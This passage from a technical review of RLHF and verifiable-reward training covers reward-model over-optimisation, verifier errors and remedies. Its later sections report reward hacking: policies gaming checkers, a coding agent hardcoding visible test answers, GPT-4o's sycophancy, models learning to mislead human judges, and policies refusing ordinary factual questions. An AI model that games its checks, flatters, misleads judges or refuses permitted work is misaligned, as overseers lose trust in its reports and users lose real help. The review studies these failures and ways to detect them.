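Training the model to imitate example answers had already cut the rate of made-up information to 7.8%, but the rate more than doubled after reinforcement learning. This may be because labellers were told to put helpfulness first when they ranked the training answers, so the reward model may have scored fuller answers higher even though they had more room for mistakes. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model overall, but summaries, extraction and questions about a given text made up less than 9% of the prompts, so this preference does not show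 that they liked the made-up information. On TruthfulQA, all the improvement came after supervised fine-tuning.

The models became better at doing what users asked, whether or not the request was a good one. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. The two were about equal without that instruction, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. InstructGPT showed no improvement on two tests of social bias, which measured whether a model assigned a higher probability to one version of a sentence than to another, such as versions that differ in gender. When it was told to be respectful, its probabilities favored one version more strongly, which the tests count as greater bias.

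InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories, including that a sock might help the brain return from its altered state. The researchers thought the training data contained too few such questions. The model also hedged on questions with a clear answer, such as what happens when a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin, and struggled with requests that set several conditions, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

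InstructGPT had some abilities that went beyond what labellers had taught it. Its fine-tuning data was more than 96% English and contained little code, but the model could write a story in French and answer questions about a program. It sometimes replied in English to a request in another language. The team did not measure these abilities systematically.

### What held-out labellers can show

In all four studies, the main evidence of success is that labellers preferred the trained policy's answers. If these labellers are the same people who trained the reward model, or were hired and instructed in the same way, this shows that the policy learned their preferences, but not that the answers they prefer are good. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous", because training rewards the policy for exploiting any quirk in how labellers judge.

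Ouyang and colleagues addressed part of the problem by using held-out labellers, who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers did. The policy had therefore not simply learned the tastes of the 40 training labellers, and the result did not depend on the labellers having passed the screening test.

However, the held-out labellers came from the same companies as the training labellers and probably had similar habits. Suppose one summary of the landlord's letter reads smoothly but invents a deadline for replying, and another is clumsy but correct. If 80% of labellers judge the summaries without checking them against the letter, most of the training labellers will choose the summary with the invented deadline, and so will most of a new group hired in the same way. The copying policy of 2019 would probably have passed this test too, because new freelancers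 working quickly from the same instructions would have had the same reasons to prefer copied sentences.

Shared mistakes show up when someone checks the answers against something other than labellers' preferences. Researchers did this in 2019 when they counted accurate summaries, and researchers at Anthropic did it when they noticed the dead links. TruthfulQA provides such a check for questions with known answers, and its results support the claim that InstructGPT became more truthful, at least on questions of that kind.

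Many customer requests have no known answer, and the customer is best placed to judge the reply. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that labellers could misread what a customer wanted. Held-out labellers saw the same prompts and could misread them in the same way.

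## How optimising a reward model goes wrong, and how to notice

Optimising against a reward model can go wrong even when its scores are right on average. Suppose four summaries of the landlord's letter all deserve a score of 1, but the reward model gives them 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, which average to 1. Best-of-four sampling picks the last summary, whose score is 0.6 too high, and reinforcement learning makes that summary more likely. Selecting by score favours answers that the reward model overrates, and the winner tends to be more overrated when there are more answers to choose from.

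Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how much of a high score is genuine when the errors are pure noise. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, and the noise averages zero, an answer that scores $s$ above average is better than average by

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

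If the reward model's error varies as much as the answers' true quality, an answer that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better. Training on such a score is inefficient but harmless, because a higher score still means a better answer on average.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as answers become more unusual. Suppose labellers compared summaries of 20 to 60 words and usually chose the longer one because it covered more. The reward model may learn that length itself is good. Training can then produce 300-word summaries that score very well, although no labeller judged one that long. When the reward keeps rising while true quality falls, this is called over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues expected errors of this kind to cause most of the decline they measured.

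### A reward model in place of people

Tracking true quality throughout training would take very many human comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from Ouyang's project, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each small model, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and checked the results with the gold model.

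The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score for best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. A larger $a$ means a faster gain, and a larger $b$ means the gain wears off sooner. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

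Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$, with a score of $a^2/4b$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives $a/2b$, the peak's location, as the peak score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, with a score of $b\,e^{a/b - 1}$. The table shows these values for convenient, invented constants.

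| | Best-of-n, $a = 1$, $b = 0.2$ | Reinforcement learning, $a = 1$, $b = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ at the peak | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak, in nats | 6.3 | 20 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence at which all the gain is gone | 25 | 148 |

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so this peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

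Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ was about the same for every size, while $b$ shrank as the reward model grew. Because $b$ is in the exponent, a small drop in $b$ has a large effect. In the example, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.35 doubles the KL divergence at the peak and raises the peak score by a quarter. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

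The gold score at a given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

The gold model also makes mistakes. Among 10 answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 answers, the small model's highest-scoring one began "A tornado is usually a swirling cloud of swirling air", and the gold model gave it −0.34. Among 30,000, the highest-scoring one described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability", but the gold model gave it 0.55, more than the sponge. The experiment measures how far the small reward models depart from the gold model, so it doesn't detect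 errors they share.

### The same pattern since 2022

DPO has no separate reward model, but it over-optimises too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted this curve well. When the constraint on KL divergence was weak, most runs of the largest model did best after a quarter of the training data. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO and SLiC. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall with rubric rewards.

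Optimising against an imperfect reward model doesn't always make true quality peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still scores the right one highest. Quality can also level off instead of falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families against reward models of similar size, and measured true quality by the average score from two larger reward models. After 600 steps, 41% to 66% of the gain in reward did not appear in the larger models' scores. In one run, this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. True quality had stopped improving but had hardly fallen, which the team attributed to the KL penalty. The policies had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models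 of 2026, so the percentages may not apply to larger models.

### Noticing the problem and stopping in time

Developers can't detect over-optimisation from the reward, because it rises whether the answers are getting better or worse. They need a second measure that the policy has not trained on. The most direct is to have people compare the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version, and to stop training when people no longer prefer the newer answers. This works as long as the judges can recognise a good answer. Tests with known answers are cheaper and can run more often.

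The Chinese company DeepSeek limited its use of reward models for this reason. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the final stage of reinforcement learning for its R1 reasoning model took 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because more training on them could lead to reward hacking. A graph in the supplement shows the helpfulness model's reward rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 comparisons made by another DeepSeek model, not by people.

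The graph is good evidence that the training did damage, but it doesn't prove that the helpfulness scores were wrong. Contest programming is a different skill, and Ouyang and colleagues had found that PPO could weaken skills it was not meant to affect. New judgements of helpfulness would show whether the answers had also become less helpful.

A small KL divergence does not prove that training is going well. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model for legal questions trained with GRPO on an imperfect reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the model's accuracy on a small test set fell from 50% to 33%, while the recorded KL divergence was still below 0.01.

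The size of the gradient, which measures how strongly training is changing the model's parameters, may give an earlier warning. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that it rose as a policy began to exploit a language-model judge. They argue that many exploits depend on sharp peaks in the reward. At these peaks, a small change to an answer, such as odd formatting, earns a much higher score, though true quality seldom changes so abruptly.

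The team therefore added a penalty on large gradients. They tested it on general requests, with GPT-4.1 Nano supplying the preferences and judging the results. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference answers was 26% before reinforcement learning, 44% after training without a penalty, 53% with a KL penalty and 59% with the gradient penalty. The team stopped every run early, so the KL penalty seems to have achieved more here than early stopping alone, unlike in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. But they also tuned the strength of each penalty, which gave the penalised runs more chances to do well. The gradient penalty can't help if the reward model overrates a broad class of answers, because such an error has no sharp peak.

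### Retraining, combining and checking

Retraining the reward model on the current policy's answers corrects errors that training has exposed. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that if $k$ rounds of retraining divide the distance $d$ equally, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same, the final gold score would rise by $b\,d\log k$. In the example above, three rounds would more than double the peak score of 1.79. However, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that although retraining reduced over-optimisation, the gains began to level off after three rounds. Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, though it left the policy less room to improve.

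Another common remedy is to score each answer with two reward models and use the lower score as the reward, since one model may give a lower score to an answer that the other overrates. Wang and colleagues tried this with reward models from two families. They also tried a length penalty and several kinds of audit, in which a more reliable score replaced the ordinary one for some answers, and the policy received an extra penalty if the original score had been much too high. Two judge models from a separate family compared the trained policies' answers with those from the policy before reinforcement learning.

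| Remedy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Length penalty | 60.4% |
| Lower score of two reward models | 61.4% |
| Random audit of 2% of answers, large fine | 67.2% |
| Random audit of 20% of answers, small fine | 71.4% |
| Audit of answers that two reward models scored very differently | 73.1% |

Combining the two reward models made the answers much longer and worked worse than using no remedy, probably because the models shared some weaknesses. If both models overrate long answers, the lower of their two scores will still be too high. This was one test with small models, and earlier studies found that combining reward models helped. Audits worked better but require a more reliable judge. Each remedy had only two or three training runs, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

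Training the reward model on more comparisons helped without any special method. In a separate test with best-of-64 sampling, the unconfirmed share of the reward gain fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

### Length and formatting

The policies trained by Wang and colleagues learned to write longer answers, as Stiennon's did. In one group of policies, average length rose from 218 to 847 tokens. Length was associated with 14% to 30% of the reward that the true standard did not confirm. This estimate is a correlation and partly overlaps with formatting, since lists and headings also add length.

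When the team edited answers and scored them again, formatting had the largest effect they found. Stripping it removed 35% of the unconfirmed gain when a Qwen policy trained against a Qwen reward model, but at most 4% with a Llama reward model, so only some reward models have this weakness. The team also examined three series of published Tulu and OLMo models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In all three, formatting became more common by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed level during training with verifiable rewards.

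Developers can easily notice this failure by plotting average length against reward during training, and by comparing answers of similar length to see whether quality has also improved. Fixing it is harder. The length penalty in the table cut answers to an average of 152 tokens, but judges liked them less than the long ones. In the DPO experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, a correction for length improved win rates among answers of equal length, but over-optimisation continued and may have got worse. DeepSeek addressed the problem in its preference data, by keeping the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length. That removes the most obvious reason for a reward model to favour long answers, but DeepSeek still ran into reward hacking.

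### Flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

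A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributed the problem to an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change.

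Before release, the update had scored well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The user trial was unlikely to catch the flattery because it measured user approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win.

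A direct test is to ask a factual question neutrally, ask it again while suggesting a wrong answer, and measure how often the model changes its reply. Wang and colleagues did this with 300 questions. Their policies often followed the wrong suggestion, but reinforcement learning made them no more likely to do so. Their reward models scored such replies about the same as others, so training did little to encourage them. This fits OpenAI's explanation that flattery grew after the company added a reward that favoured it.

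OpenAI said it would test for flattery before each release, give more weight to testers' impressions and treat behaviour problems as grounds for delaying a launch. As a stopgap, it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the flattery within hours but did not undo the training. Contractors on the project that Cox described in 2026 were still working to make ChatGPT less flattering.

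### Answers that persuade without being right

If judges can't tell whether an answer is correct, training may reward answers for sounding correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a short program. People then had three minutes to judge whether each reading answer was correct, and ten minutes to judge each program.

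Two experiments used reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences about chatbot responses. In the programming experiment, the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a trial had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of the reward | Human judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
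|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Reinforcement learning barely improved the models' accuracy, but human judges approved of their answers more often. In the first experiment, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. One trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of economic figures, and a judge accepted the answer because of those figures. The models' incorrect programs became harder to read and more often passed all the tests the judges wrote.

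However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports bugs in the training set-up that made the experiments unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. The code cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, so the policy usually lacked the text it needed to answer. The reward models received none of the story. When the critics repeated one experiment with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward.

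Wen and colleagues replied that shortened texts are common in practice and that real judges don't have time to check long sources either. The critics did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two experiments. The original results are good evidence that a policy can learn to persuade when neither it nor the reward model can check the facts, but weak evidence about how often this happens in a well-run system.

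Wang and colleagues asked their policies about studies, towns and companies that don't exist. Policies trained against a Qwen reward model, which favoured confident detail, invented facts in 97% to 100% of cases. Those trained against a Llama reward model invented facts much less often, but many stopped answering ordinary factual questions and explained how to look up the answer. One group of these policies left 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 21% before reinforcement learning. The legal model in *Better Call Reward* lost 43 percentage points of accuracy over its full training run, while its answers grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

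A warning sign is that judges' approval rises while accuracy on questions with known answers does not. Adding more judges of the same kind won't help. Judges need more time, access to the source, and tests prepared in advance. Wen and colleagues also tried automatic detection, with less promising results. The detector, which uses a model's internal activity, had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models.

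### A sign error in the code

Ziegler's policy wrote nothing but explicit text because of a different kind of failure, a programming error that reversed the reward before it reached the policy. The labellers had judged correctly and the reward model had learned their preferences. A more accurate reward model would have made the results worse, because it would have identified more precisely what labellers disliked.

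Over-optimisation raises the reward model's score while people's opinion of the answers falls, whereas a sign error lowers both. A developer can spot a sign error within a few updates by plotting the reward model's original score as well as the final number that the training algorithm receives. A short trial run on a task with an obvious right answer should also expose the mistake before the real training starts.

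Ziegler's labellers saw the explicit text but could not stop the training run. The researchers later suggested a mechanism like the cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to halt the production line.

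## Replacing the reward model with an automatic check

Before a program can check a model's answer, it has to find that answer in the model's working. In an example from Lambert's textbook, a model adds up the prime numbers below 20 and puts the total, 77, in a box with a mathematical typesetting command, so that a short pattern search can find it. If the model omits the box, the program finds no answer and gives no reward, even if 77 appears in the last sentence.

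For code, the model's function must usually pass every test to earn the reward. Some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed, which helps a model that rarely passes them all but also rewards code that doesn't work. A program can also check simple requirements about form, such as a word limit.

### Tülu 3's recipe and results

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) and published a full recipe for it. They kept PPO and the KL penalty from RLHF. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong answer earned none, and an answer that hit the length limit before finishing lost 10.

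The training set had about 30,000 prompts. Half were maths problems, split evenly between GSM8K (grade-school questions) and MATH (competition questions). The other half were ordinary requests with an added requirement that a program could check. Training started from models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

| Test | 8 billion parameters, before and after | 70 billion, before and after | 405 billion, before and after |
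|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3, 87.6 | 93.5, 93.5 | 94.2, 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0, 43.7 | 62.3, 63.0 | 59.9, 67.3 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.1, 82.4 | 82.6, 83.2 | 85.0, 86.0 |
| Safety | 87.2, 85.5 | 89.0, 88.3 | 85.5, 86.7 |
| Average of all tests | 64.4, 64.8 | 75.9, 76.0 | 79.6, 80.7 |

The gains were mostly small and limited to the skills that the programs checked. Some runs of the smallest model reached 89.4 on GSM8K, but they tended to do worse on other tests, so the team chose a more balanced version. Over-optimisation also occurred, as policies that moved further from the starting model usually had lower average scores. In a separate experiment, adding a reward model's score to the result of the check worked less well on GSM8K than using the check alone and made the average scores noisier.

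### Comparing answers within a group

PPO's value function is hard to train when a model reasons at length, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO, which DeepSeek developed, does without one. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

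Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

Suppose the policy writes 16 answers and 4 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$. A reward of 10 for a right answer would give the same advantages, because the mean and standard deviation would both be ten times as large.

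| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

If the answers to a question are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from that question. Developers therefore need questions that the current policy sometimes gets right. When the policy rarely gets a question right, a single right answer gets a very large boost.

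GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so when the answer is right, training also reinforces any mistaken steps that led to it. GRPO uses PPO's clipping but adds the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of to each token's reward. DeepSeek's researchers argued that a penalty on each token can indirectly discourage long answers.

In a comparison on MATH, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but after tuning it did nearly as well. GRPO therefore needs less tuning, and it also saves memory.

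### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known demonstration of RLVR came in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a first model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without supervised fine-tuning or a reward model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3-Base, its 671-billion-parameter pretrained model, on maths, code and logic problems.

The reward had two parts with equal weight. The accuracy reward came from comparing the final answer with the known answer or running the code against tests. The format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags. Training ran for 10,400 steps, and at each step the policy generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Every 400 steps, the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy, so the KL penalty did not keep the policy close to its starting point.

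On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are numbers, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning grew much longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although it wasn't specifically rewarded for doing either. Part of the improvement came at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

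The team said they did not use a learned reward model for reasoning because they had found that policies hack such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the reward models takes a lot of computation and complicates the process.

### Why DeepSeek brought reward models back for R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and at answering open-domain questions, which its training had not covered. For R1, the team therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, followed by a round of RLVR. They then fine-tuned the model on both reasoning and general tasks, and finished with reinforcement learning on a combined reward:

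$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

The first two parts applied to different prompts. Reasoning questions received the same rule-based reward as in R1-Zero, and general requests received a reward model's score plus the format reward.

| Prompts | Number | What determined the main reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with the known answer |
| Programming contests | 17,000 | Tests |
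| Bug fixes | 8,000 | Tests |
| Multiple-choice science | 22,000 | Match with the correct option |
| Logic puzzles | 15,000 | Automatic check |
| Helpfulness | 66,000 | Helpfulness reward model |
| Harmlessness | 12,000 | Safety reward model |

The helpfulness model scored only the final reply, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the reasoning too. DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe, not on comparisons. The language reward, which applied to all prompts, was the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. It slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning easier for people to read. This reward shows that a program can sometimes measure part of a subjective quality like readability.

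The earlier round of RLVR had raised AIME accuracy from 59.0% to 74.0% but did little for general requests. Scores rose from 50.1 to 55.8 on AlpacaEval, a test of chatbot answers, and fell from 77.0 to 73.2 on ArenaHard, a similar test. In the final stage, AlpacaEval rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The ArenaHard gain may overstate how much people would prefer the new answers, because DeepSeek used that benchmark's prompt format to create the comparisons for its helpfulness model. The team limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 steps because of the reward hacking described in the previous section.

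### Ranking by correctness first

R1 gave most prompts either a check or a reward model's score. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, used both for the same answer. Their method sorts a group of answers by correctness, then uses the second score to order the correct answers among themselves and the wrong answers among themselves. The advantage falls in equal steps from 2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst:

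$$A_i = 2 - (\text{rank}_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G - 1}$$

Suppose two correct answers score 0.8 and 0.3, and two wrong ones score 0.9 and 0.2. The correct answers get advantages of 2 and 0.67, and the wrong ones get −0.67 and −2. A weighted sum with 20% of the weight on correctness would rank the wrong answer that scored 0.9 above the correct one that scored 0.3.

The second score came from a process reward model, which rates the reasoning steps. The team trained models with 7 billion parameters and compared several ways of using the two scores.

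| Reward | Average accuracy on seven maths tests |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 37.4% |
| Rank by process score only | 37.1% |
| Sum with equal weights | 37.5% |
| Sum with 80% of the weight on correctness | 39.5% |
| Correctness first, then process score | 42.1% |

On four medical tests, G3PO averaged 65.2%, compared with 62.7% for correctness alone. On assessing the risk of bias in clinical trials, it averaged 59.5%, above the 57.7% for correctness alone but below the 60.8% for a specialised method that uses a program to check each step.

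Pronesti and colleagues attributed the gain to giving correctness strict priority. That can't be the whole explanation, because a sum with 80% of the weight on correctness also puts every correct answer above every wrong one when process scores lie between 0 and 1. The equal spacing of the ranks may also matter. The maths results come from a single training run per method, so chance could explain some of the difference.

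G3PO reduced the damage from reward hacking but did not stop it. When the team trained three times as long, the average process score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 while accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.6%. With a simple sum, the process score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%. But G3PO depends heavily on the check. If the program wrongly rejects a correct answer, that answer ranks below every accepted one, however well it is reasoned.

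### Correct answers marked wrong

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards and found many exceptions to some researchers' claim that automatic checks are almost impossible to game.

Programs that compare a final answer with a reference answer rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a correct one. For example, a rule-based program may treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as different answers (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025). In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. *TinyV* (2025) found that the most common causes were differences in language, formatting and notation. Sometimes the reference answer is wrong, and the program then rejects every correct answer.

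*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to find these errors without a human judge. A developer rewrites the known answer without changing its meaning, for example by turning 1/2 into 0.5. If the program rejects the new version, it must be wrong. In an audit of this kind, four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers.

Wrongly rejected answers usually slow learning more than they distort it. Suppose a program accepts a share $p$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $q$ of right ones, both at random. The average difference in reward between right and wrong answers then shrinks from 1 to

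$$J = 1 - p - q$$

If the program rejects 10% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one, $J$ is 0.9. If it misjudges 40% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.2, but right answers still receive more reward on average. In one experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 72.0% on 500 MATH problems after training with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. At 50%, $J$ is zero and the model learned nothing. A Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%, so tolerance varies a good deal between models.

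### Wrong answers that pass

Errors that a policy can learn to exploit do much more harm. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic-style tasks, accuracy was 85.6% after training with a correct checker, but 0.6% after training with one that also accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy had learned to write the word instead of solving the problem.

Real checkers have subtler gaps. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a rule that explained the difference, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models instead listed which trains went east. A program that tests the answer only on the trains in the question accepts such a list. The team also tested each answer on the same trains with new names, where a list fails but a real rule still works.

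GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which were trained with RLVR, sometimes submitted lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't show that RLVR caused the behaviour. To test this, the team trained two copies of the same base model with different checkers. The copy rewarded by the weaker checker increasingly passed that checker while failing the stricter one. The copy rewarded by the stricter checker showed almost no gap between the two.

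Software tests leave similar gaps because they cover only some uses of a program. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set that used several features together. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests and did much worse on the hidden ones. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. One agent, asked for a compiler, wrote a 2,900-line program that stored the answers to the visible tests instead of compiling code.

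The study measured agents while they worked on tasks, not during training. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it may reflect a lack of ability, since combining features is harder than building each one and weaker models had larger gaps. Either way, a reward based on the visible tests would have been too high.

Even a formal proof checker can accept a proof of the wrong statement. Lean, a widely used checker, can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches the intended problem.

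A correct final answer can also follow from bad reasoning. On a four-option question, a policy that guesses will get about 4 of 16 answers right, and GRPO will give each of those an advantage of 1.73, regardless of the reasoning before it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concluded that rewarding only the final answer does not ensure that the written reasoning affects the answer or that a reader can verify the answer from it.

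Counting a checker's errors does not show which ones training will amplify. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem. Before training, 12.8% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5%, because the model used the same parameters for every problem and the checker penalised that answer on the other 63. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share averaged 16.0%, but it varied widely between runs. With a larger step size, it rose in all ten runs. Li and colleagues recommend first fixing the errors that let a model repeat one wrong answer on many questions.

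### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They often compare how many problems a model solves in one attempt with how many it solves at least once in many attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on one attempt, but has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. If RLVR raises its accuracy to 80%, the model becomes far more useful, although it could already find the solution before training.

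*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an influential study in which RLVR often made models more accurate on a single attempt but did not increase, and sometimes reduced, the range of problems they could solve given many attempts. One explanation is that GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every sampled answer is wrong.

The training objective doesn't impose this limit. With Tülu 3's reward of 10 and the KL coefficient of 0.05 used for its smallest model, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$, so even a right answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance would become almost certain. Training falls short of this optimum because the policy first has to find a right answer by sampling. The curriculum paper argues that harder problems need some outside structure before the reward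 becomes informative.

Others dispute the original finding. Pronesti and colleagues cite a 2026 study that attributes it to the choice of metric and finds real gains when the metric accounts for the reasoning.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find where in a model's answers reinforcement learning makes a difference. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the original model write the answers but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain on its own.

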